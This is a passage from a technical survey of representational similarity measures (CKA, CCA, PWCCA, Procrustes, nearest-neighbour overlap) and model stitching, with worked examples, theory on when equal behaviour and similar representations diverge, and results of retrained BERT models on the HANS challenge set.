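Linear CKA compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. Entry (i, j) of the matrix XXᵀ is the dot product of model A's activations for inputs i and j, so the matrix is a table of similarities between inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It can be computed without building the tables:

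CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotation and scaling do not affect it, but other linear maps do.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns of activity that both models contain. It finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs, and calls this correlation ρ₁. It then finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has m pairs, where m is the smaller of p and q. The usual score is the mean,

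CCA(X, Y) = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ,

which ignores any invertible linear map. It counts a barely active direction as much as a dominant one. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead gives more weight to the patterns that account for more of A's activity:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is A's i-th weighted sum over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is column j of X. Because the weights depend on individual units, rotating the representation can change the score, and only scaling is guaranteed to leave it unchanged. The weights come from A alone, so swapping the models may change the score.

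Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation R of one representation onto the other. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that scaling has no effect. The squared distance is then

min ‖Y − XR‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_* = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*,

where ‖M‖_* is the sum of M's singular values. It runs from 0 for identical geometry to 2.

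Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the question of which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k other inputs with the nearest activations in models A and B. The overlap is

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/(nk)) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. It ignores rotation, scaling and, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out, any change that keeps the order of the distances. Such a change can still lower CKA.

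A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated units, whose activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. In the first case, the models' high-variance units carry the same signal and their low-variance units are unrelated. In the second case, only the low-variance units match.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Only the large units match | Only the small units match |
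|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, scaling | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | Scaling | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = same) | Rotation, scaling | 0.02 | 1.98 |

In both pairs, the models share exactly one of their two signals. Mean CCA gives both pairs the same score, but CKA scores the first as practically identical and the second as unrelated. None of these scores depends on which signal the readout uses.

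### How CKA can miss what a prediction depends on

CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so a few large directions can determine almost the entire score. Take a representation with one direction of variance 100 and ten directions of variance 1, and make a second version by deleting the ten. In units of variance, ‖YᵀX‖²_F is 100², ‖YᵀY‖_F is 100 and ‖XᵀX‖_F is √(100² + 10 × 1²) = √10,010. Therefore

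CKA = 100² / (100 × √10,010) = 100/√10,010 ≈ 0.9995.

The ten deleted directions held 9% of the variance but only 0.1% of the sum of squared variances. If the correct label depends on them, a readout could always be right on the full version but only guess on the reduced one, even though CKA would still be 0.9995. Ding and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they deleted components from a real language model.

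The squared Procrustes distance between the two versions is 0.09, which is small on a scale from 0 to 2 but far easier to notice than a 0.0005 drop in CKA. Mean CCA is a perfect 1 because the full version exactly contains the one direction left in the reduced version. Nearest-neighbour overlap would change the most. Among 1,000 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours in the reduced version typically lie about 0.1 units away along the large direction, while the ten deleted directions separate two typical inputs by about 4.5 units, so restoring those directions would replace most of the neighbours.

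### The layer and the inputs

A similarity score can change with the pair of layers compared and the inputs used. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different later ones. Comparing early layers may therefore make candidates look alike even if their later layers differ. The layer just before the readout is closer to the prediction.

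Candidates with the same architecture have corresponding layers, so the tester can choose in advance which layer to compare. Studies of different architectures often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this inflates the reported similarity, because the highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one. In its simulations with unrelated random activations, the maximum CKA rose with the number of layers.

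Two models' representations may be similar on familiar photographs but different on unfamiliar ones, so the measured similarity depends on the inputs. Someone worried about a distribution shift can measure similarity on unlabelled inputs from the new source, which doesn't necessarily require a larger sample. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) compared image networks on ImageNet photographs and on images from another distribution, and the sampling error fell similarly on both as the sample grew.

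### Too few inputs

With few inputs and many units, CKA is high even for unrelated representations. For two unrelated models, each with p independent units of equal variance, CKA on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p). With 4,096 units, it is about 0.95 for 200 inputs, 0.5 for 4,096 inputs and 0.09 for 40,960. This matters in practice because some methods use few inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that REEF, a method for tracing the origin of language models, uses 200. Real representations usually have a few dominant directions, which makes their effective number of dimensions smaller than p and reduces the bias.

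Xiong and colleagues explain where the bias comes from. The standard calculation runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Those entries are large in both models' tables whether or not the models are related. A corrected calculation sets the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero, giving K and L, and replaces each of the three terms in CKA with

h(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

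where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and 1 is a column of ones. Debiased CKA is h(K, L)/√(h(K, K) · h(L, L)). *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked it by shuffling the inputs of one model, which destroys any real relationship. With 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, the score was at most 0.00054.

The correction is not perfect. Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an estimator free of bias. They recommend no single measure, but they analyse a relative of CKA that does have one, the centered kernel distance. It is the distance between the two similarity tables without CKA's division by their sizes, so it also changes when one model's activations are simply larger. The variance of its squared value is at most proportional to

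D²ε + ε², with ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q,

where D is the true distance. The rate does not get worse for complicated inputs such as photographs, and estimates are more precise for similar models. The terms in p and q arise because the theory treats the recorded units as a sample from a larger population, as in recordings from a brain. On that view, adding inputs without adding units eventually stops helping. A tester who records every unit of two particular layers has only the sampling of inputs to worry about.

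After a small correction for sampling error, this distance also lets us represent the candidates as points in space, with the distances between them preserved exactly, so that standard clustering methods can group them. Procrustes distances do not in general allow this.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the inputs of one model many times, recompute the score each time and take the 95th percentile τ of the results. The calibrated score is

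max(0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ)),

where s is the observed score and s_max the highest possible one. If a study reports the maximum over layers, the same maximum has to be taken in every shuffle. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, linear CKA between the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered this to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

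Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion that only neighbourhoods become more alike. They argue that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, because the chance level of the maximum grows with the models' effective dimension. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the trend's direction.

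This dispute is less important for a candidate pool than it may seem, because retrained copies of one model will nearly always be more similar than shuffled data, so passing that test provides little information about them. The tester needs to know whether a CKA of 0.93 differs meaningfully from one of 0.96, and the range of scores across many pairs of seeds is a better reference for this.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the number of units. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1%. But the score still depends on n. Shi and colleagues show that with k fixed, adding inputs brings the neighbours closer, so the measure compares the models at a finer scale and the overlap tends to fall. In their tests, the overlap stayed roughly stable when k grew in proportion to n.

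### Noise in the activations and in the training data

Some networks give different activations each time they process the same input, for instance if dropout stays on. Xiong and colleagues show that their estimator is unbiased with one pass per input if the noise is independent across units. If the noise is correlated, the estimator needs two passes per input to be unbiased. For most candidate pools, it is easier to switch dropout off.

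Noise in the training data has a different effect, because it changes what the models learn. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy datasets from the same source. For a linear network with two layers they derive the correlation between the directions that two such networks learn. Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio and a the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation is

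s/(s + 1/(a − 1)) if a > 1, and a·s/(s + 1/(1 − a)) if a < 1.

With equal amounts of signal and noise (s = 1), the correlation is 0.17 at a = 0.5, 0.09 at a = 1.1 and 0.8 at a = 5. It is lowest near a = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. Experiments that used a neighbour-based measure showed a similar dip with nonlinear networks and real data. Greater similarity did not always go with better accuracy on new data.

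The members of a candidate pool share their training data, so these numbers do not carry over directly. They do suggest that models with a low similarity score may have fitted noise differently rather than found several good solutions to the task.

### Model stitching

The measures so far compare geometry and take no account of what the rest of the network does with it. Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's representation. The tester cuts both models, keeps the early layers of the source model A and the later layers of the receiving model B, and joins them with a simple connector T:

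input → early layers of A → T → later layers of B → prediction.

The connector T is usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The tester freezes both half-networks and trains only T, normally to predict the correct labels. If the joined model is about as accurate as B alone, the representations count as compatible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links stitching to geometry in theory by showing that kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

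Early results supported the idea that independently trained networks learn interchangeable representations. Then Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that layers at very different depths could often be joined into a network with high accuracy, although early and late layers are supposed to serve different functions.

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), is that a connector trained on labels can succeed by producing activations that the receiving model never normally has but that happen to lead to the right answer. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector separated the connector's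 output from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the joined models were highly accurate.

They also tested whether each measure rates a layer as more similar to itself than to other layers in the same network, and whether it rates the layer at the same depth as the most similar one in another network. Stitching trained on labels often failed even the first test.

| Method | Finds the same layer in one ResNet | Finds the same layer in one transformer | Finds the matching layer in another ResNet | Finds the matching layer in another transformer |
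|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |

CKA was the best measure at matching layers between networks, but even it found the matching transformer layer only about a third of the time. The test assumes that layers at the same depth serve the same function, which is plausible for retrained copies but not guaranteed.

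### Stitching together models that use different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raise a more serious objection for someone choosing between candidates. They trained one model to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour while the digit varied at random. They then trained the connector on images in which each digit always had the same background colour, so either cue gave the right answer. The early layers of the colour model, joined to the later layers of the digit model, scored higher than the digit model alone. The two models were therefore compatible by the usual standard, even though the colour model would fail if the digits' colours changed.

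The colour model might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a source model on plain coloured squares and joined it to a model trained on grey digits. They also trained the connector only on coloured squares. The joined model classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiving model's 99% on digits. They then replaced the source model with random noise arranged in clusters. A model trained on ImageNet assigned the noise to the correct clusters at least 96.6% of the time at each of the last four of the six junctions.

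In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a connector trained on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 had to produce the answer 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. They conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the source model sorts inputs into separate clusters, which the connector can map onto the receiving model's classes. Accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap.

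Testing the joined model on images where colour and digit conflict would expose the difference, but so would testing the two original models on those images, which requires no connector.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider failure good evidence that two representations are incompatible, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may not have found a working connector, or that the source model may be less accurate to begin with.

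### Proposed repairs

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the connector to reproduce the receiving model's own activations rather than the labels. It minimises the average of

‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖,

where a(x) and b(x) are the two models' activations for input x at the cut. This discourages abnormal activations, and it always identified a layer as most similar to itself. The joined model's accuracy identified the matching layer in another ResNet 66% of the time. The remaining distance between the activations did so 93% of the time, close to CKA. Between transformers, the two versions managed only 12% and 25%.

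Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that direct matching is too strict because it penalises differences in activity that the later layers ignore. Their alternative, functional latent alignment, compares the joined model with the receiving model at the cut and at every later layer before the readout. It divides the mismatch at each layer by the size of the receiving model's activations and, by default, weights all layers equally. A difference at the cut therefore counts more if it persists through the later layers.

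They also address the problem of different cues by changing the inputs used to train the connector. Starting from random noise, they adjust an input until the source model's activations nearly match those for a real image. If the source model uses only colour, the generated input may have the right colour but no recognisable digit, and a receiving model that uses shape will respond to it differently than to the real image. When the connector is trained on these inputs, the targets must come from the receiving model, because the correct labels don't show how that model responds to them. The tester then measures how closely the joined model's probabilities match the receiving model's on real images. A mismatch in cues lowers this agreement.

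In tests with ResNet-18 models, this method distinguished models that relied on different information but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar. It also showed that ordinary image classifiers and those trained to resist malicious alterations have less in common than earlier stitching studies suggested. The method still depends on how well the generated inputs cover the features the source model ignores.

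Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, also objects that stitching works in only one direction and may draw on activity that doesn't affect the source model's own behaviour. His method learns a rotation for each model that separates the activity relevant to behaviour from the rest. It then swaps the relevant part between models, in both directions, and checks whether each model behaves as the swapped information implies. The method suits larger pools because it needs only one rotation per model, whereas ordinary stitching of ten candidates in both directions needs 90 connectors for each layer. Most of his experiments use small models trained on counting tasks.

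## What mathematics shows about representation and behaviour coming apart

A small example shows how representations and predictions can give opposite verdicts on the same candidates. The inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂. In training, x₁ is +1 or −1 equally often and x₂ is always 0. Three models each store two numbers and then predict a class:

- A stores (x₁, x₂) and predicts the sign of x₁.
- B stores (x₁, x₂) and predicts the sign of x₁ + 5x₂.
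- C stores (x₁, 10x₂) and predicts the sign of x₁.

On training inputs all three store (x₁, 0) and predict the sign of x₁, so every pair has a CKA of 1 and no disagreement. Now suppose the data shift, and x₂ also becomes +1 or −1, independently of x₁. A and C still make the same predictions, but C's second unit now varies ten times as much as A's, which gives

CKA(A, C) = (1² + 10²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(1² + 100²)) = 101/(√2 · √10,001) ≈ 0.71.

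A and B still store the same numbers, so their CKA stays at 1. But 5x₂ always outweighs x₁, so B now follows x₂ and disagrees with A on half of the inputs.

| Pair | CKA in training | Disagreement in training | CKA after the shift | Disagreement after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| A and C | 1 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| B and C | 1 | 0% | 0.71 | 50% |

Removing duplicates using CKA on the shifted inputs would discard B and keep A and C, which behave identically. If the correct label is the sign of x₁, A and C are always right and B is right half the time; the reverse is true if the label is the sign of x₂. Mean CCA would correctly rate A and C as equivalent, because it ignores the factor of ten, but it would also rate A and B as equivalent, since they differ only in their readouts.

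No measurement on training inputs, or on a test set from the same source, could detect the disagreement between A and B, because B's weight of 5 multiplies zero on all of those inputs. For the same reason, the gradient of the training error with respect to that weight is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weight at its starting value, which depends on the seed. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would gradually shrink it. Unlabelled inputs from the new source are enough to detect the disagreement, but not to determine which model is right.

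Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This is consistent with the example because they call two representations functionally similar if both contain the same information about the label, so that ideal readouts would do equally well on either. A and B meet that definition, since retraining B's readout on shifted data could turn B into A. The theorem is therefore useful to someone who plans to retrain the readout, but it guarantees nothing about a model deployed without retraining.

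### Every optimal solution of a linear network

Such cases can arise without anyone building them by hand. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse completely. The hidden representation is h = W₁x, the output is W₂h, and training minimises the squared error. The result holds for any training data and learning algorithm, provided the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the function.

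They divide the input space into three parts. Relevant directions vary in the training data, and the best linear prediction depends on them. Irrelevant directions also vary, but the best linear prediction does not depend on them. Unobserved directions do not occur in the training data. In the example above, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is unobserved. A third feature, x₃, would be irrelevant if it varied in training without affecting the label.

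The first layer of every optimal network then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ.

The columns of V are the relevant directions, and S gives the strength with which the best linear map uses each one. Pᵢ and Pᵤ extract the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input. The remaining matrices can vary. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, so the first layer can stretch and mix the relevant features in any way, provided that the second layer undoes this. Γ₁ can copy irrelevant features into the hidden layer at almost any strength, subject to a condition that lets the second layer cancel any interference. Γ₂ can be any matrix, because it multiplies only parts of the input that never occur in training.

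Different choices of Q and Γ₁ can change the representation of the training inputs themselves. Suppose the target is x₁, and x₃ is an unrelated feature with the same variance. A network can store (x₁, c·x₃) and read out only the first number, so its output is x₁ for every value of c. Its CKA with the network that has c = 0 is 1/√(1 + c⁴), which is 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.11 for c = 3. Two networks can therefore compute the same function on every possible input and have a CKA close to zero on ordinary training data.

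Braun and colleagues illustrate the point with a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy. They chose an optimal solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They also simulated random walks through the optimal solutions and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Prediction quality depended mainly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

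Γ₂ creates the opposite problem. Braun and colleagues found that the optimal solutions that also do best on a second dataset adjust only the network's response to unobserved directions. The hidden activity on the original training inputs therefore contains no information about how well a network will do on the second dataset. This is the more serious of the two problems for someone choosing between candidates, because it applies to any representational measure and any number of training inputs.

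### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Trained networks often do have similar representations, so something must narrow the range of solutions they reach. Braun and colleagues tested two candidates, random noise in the inputs and random noise in the weights, by asking which optimal solutions lose the least accuracy under each.

With input noise of variance σ², the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²_F + constant.

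The network computes the function W₂W₁, and its robustness to input noise depends only on this product. The most robust solutions do not respond to unobserved input directions, because noise pushes inputs into those directions and any response adds error. But every way of splitting the same function between the two layers is equally robust, so the representation stays nearly arbitrary.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when the readout weights that amplify it are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over P training inputs is

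(1/2P)(‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F + constant),

where X contains the training inputs as columns. Minimising this removes irrelevant activity and fixes the balance between the layers. Take a network that stores (a·x₁, c·x₃) and reads out x₁ by dividing the first number by a. Up to scaling, its penalty is a² + c² + 1/a², which is smallest at c = 0 and a = 1. In general, the table of similarities between training inputs becomes unique and depends only on the training data. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. Any two of these solutions differ by at most a rotation or reflection on the training inputs, so their CKA there is 1.

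Even these solutions contain the free term Γ₂Pᵤ. A and B can be simplified to one hidden unit each, with the same readout weight, where A's unit computes x₁ and B's computes x₁ + 5x₂. Both have the same hidden activity in training and are equally robust to weight noise, but they disagree on half of the shifted inputs. Requiring robustness to input noise would have favoured A. In a linear network, robustness to input noise therefore determines the network's behaviour in unobserved directions but not its representation, while robustness to weight noise does the reverse.

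Minimising the total squared size of the weights, which weight decay encourages, produces networks that ignore unobserved directions and have the same geometry. The networks therefore agree with one another, but if the correct label depends on x₂ after the shift, they will all be wrong.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Some of this holds at any depth. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of nonlinear unit, outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. So does replacing a unit with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. Both operations work in any hidden layer and can change CKA, so deep networks that behave identically can also differ in geometry. Deep networks can also respond in any way to directions that are missing from their training data.

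The full list of solutions and the noise theorems are proved only for two-layer linear networks. For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues ran simulations with a single hidden layer. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. In further tests with eight starting points, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing weight. The altered networks computed the same function, but their test error rose faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplication had a smaller effect because the errors of duplicated units partly average out. The pattern matches the linear theory, but it comes from small networks on an easy task.

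Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that, for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They do not claim that this class covers every pair of networks with the same function. Their example is XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Enlarged networks that computed exactly the same function had almost uncorrelated similarity tables, while some networks that computed different functions had highly correlated ones.

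They measure similarity by correlating the off-diagonal entries of two such tables, a close relative of CKA. As a ReLU network gets wider, the range of scores it could have against a fixed reference grows to a limit that is the same whatever function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, which is easily the case with images, the scores can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. The proof guarantees this range once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more hidden units than it needs, where P is the number of test inputs, so 100 inputs require 4,949 spare units. Training may never produce scores this extreme. Choosing the smallest weights again restores a unique geometry under certain conditions, which all the XOR solutions satisfy.

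*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that when the inputs have symmetries, networks with similar functions can have very different similarity tables and a low CKA. In some settings, this variation disappears as the number of units grows, but learning can produce solutions that effectively use only a few units.

### Nearly equal probabilities, dissimilar representations

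So far the models have had exactly equal outputs, at least on the training data. Retrained candidates usually have outputs that are only close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study what closeness implies for a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. Each model turns an input x into a final representation f(x), has a vector g(y) for every label y, and assigns the probability

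p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

with the sum running over all labels y′. The network that computes f can have any depth. The numbers f(x)·g(y) are called logits. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and the representations and label vectors of one of them span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Their mean CCA is therefore 1.

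Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can assign nearly equal probabilities, as measured by a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without being nearly linearly equivalent. KL divergence is the quantity from which the Jensen–Shannon divergence is built. The proof constructs two such models, and a version with four labels in two dimensions shows how it works.

In a simple example, the first model's label vectors lie on a circle in the order cat, dog, truck, ship, a quarter turn apart and each of length ρ. Every image's representation has length 1 and points in the direction of its own label vector. The second model uses the order cat, truck, dog, ship, and each cluster of images moves with its label. Both models always predict the correct label with the same probability, and their predictions differ only in how they rank the wrong labels. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives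 "dog" a logit of 0 and "truck" a logit of −ρ, and the second model swaps these values.

Lengthening the label vectors while keeping the representations fixed makes both models more confident. The probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with them, but no measure of similarity between the representations changes.

| Length ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Squared logit distance | CKA and mean CCA |
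|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 72 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 200 | 0.5 |

Nielsen and colleagues' own simulation gave a starker contrast. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but training may not find them. As evidence that something similar happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations. In one run the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their output distributions differed substantially. Two dimensions also force the classes into a circular order that wider layers don't need. In separate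 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A guarantee requires a distance that doesn't discount unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues use log-probabilities, so a drop in probability from 1 to 1 in 1,000 counts as much as a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. For each label, they standardise the two models' log-probabilities and measure how much their difference varies from input to input. Their distance is the largest such variation, together with matching terms that compare variation across labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final representations, expressed through the label vectors, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only for ε below 1/(2M), or about 0.001 for a layer of 512 units. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the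 bound to apply.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaces this with a simpler distance, the squared difference between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs and with each model's logits centred at zero. Writing it as d², the result is

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where m is the number of dimensions and μ the m-th largest variance among the principal directions of the first model's logits. In the four-label example, d² is 2ρ², m is 2 and μ is ρ², so the bound is 0 at every length and correctly promises nothing. To guarantee a mean CCA of 0.9, the squared distance would have to be a tenth as large.

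A small KL divergence limits the logit distance if no label's probability falls below some τ, but the conversion factor is 4(log τ)²/τ, or about 190,000 for τ = 0.001. Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not remove the problem.

The follow-up also trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On a synthetic task, students that matched the teacher's logits had a mean CCA of 0.999 with the teacher, compared with 0.58 for students that minimised the KL divergence. Both groups were 99.9% accurate. The students that matched logits also ended up with the lower KL divergence, so the comparison is not a pure test of the theorem.

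All these distances are averages over a chosen set of inputs. The one-unit versions of A and B have identical logits in training, so even a logit distance of zero there does not show whether they differ in unobserved directions.

### When hard tasks force networks to align

The results so far suggest that similar representations are a matter of luck. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue instead, in *Contravariance Theory*, that hard tasks have so few economical solutions that networks trained on them must converge.

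They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match up to rescaling. Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment of the units in use. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink, the point where its summed input crosses zero, and the next layer depends on its output. A linear map can neither create nor remove a kink, so if the layers before and after the nonlinearity both match, the two networks' kinks must coincide. Two units with kinks in the same place compute the same quantity up to a factor.

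This lets us measure a task's difficulty as the smallest number of units a layer must use to reach a given loss. The share of matched units is at least that number divided by the layer's width. If a task needs 600 used units in a layer of 768, at least 78% of the units must match.

A further theorem explains why networks would be weakly aligned. If two networks match at their final layer, and no layer contains redundant units, then they also match at every earlier layer, except for a set of weight settings that has probability zero under any smooth distribution. These proofs cover deep networks with ReLU units or softplus units, a smoothed version of ReLU. For transformers, the theory predicts matching units inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, but not in the main stream of activations that connects them.

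A version for approximate matches is harder to apply. Each step back through the layers can multiply the error by some factor, which Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate. If each layer doubled the error, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, and the bound would be uninformative unless the final layers matched almost perfectly.

The main dispute is over redundancy. Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually get larger as their tasks get harder, so the number of possible implementations need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi answer that the relevant comparison is between the number of units used and the width of the layer, not the total number of weights. They add that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They acknowledge that minimality still needs testing, for example by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

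Even if they are right, ordinary CKA need not be high. Suppose two networks use the same two uncorrelated features to compute the same function, but one contains M copies of the first feature and the other contains M copies of the second. Then

CKA = 2M/(M² + 1),

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Banning duplicates doesn't solve this for ReLU networks, because multiplying a unit's activity by √M has the same effect on CKA as making M copies. Yamins and Nayebi therefore propose correcting for scale and duplication before computing CKA, and prove that the corrected score approaches 1 as weak alignment becomes exact.

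A high CKA is more informative than a low one. As linear CKA approaches 1, one representation gets closer to being a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. However, the general bound on the remaining error is loose because it shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − CKA. At a CKA of 0.9999, that root is still 0.1, so the bound allows small differences that a readout may depend on.

Contravariance theory also does not determine how networks behave along unobserved directions, because its theorems concern the inputs that belong to the task. A harder task may help indirectly if its training data are more varied and so leave fewer directions unobserved. But two networks can match unit for unit on every training input and still differ on other inputs, as the one-unit versions of A and B do whenever x₂ is nonzero.

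## What retrained models do on challenge sets

Retraining experiments show that the hidden differences theory allows also arise in ordinary training. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral.

### A shortcut in sentence pairs

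In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 labelled sentence pairs. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On 9,815 held-out, in-distribution pairs, the models' accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

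The models were then tested on HANS, a challenge set that targets three shortcuts. The lexical overlap shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This is wrong when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor." The subsequence shortcut is to give that answer whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply that the actor danced. The constituent shortcut is to give it whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to imply that the artist slept.

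HANS has 30 subcategories. In half of them the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100% where it works and 0% where it fails, while a model that guesses scores 50% on both. All 100 BERT models scored at least 93% on each of the three groups of pairs where a shortcut works. Their accuracy varied most on pairs where lexical overlap is misleading:

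| Construction | Example of a hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
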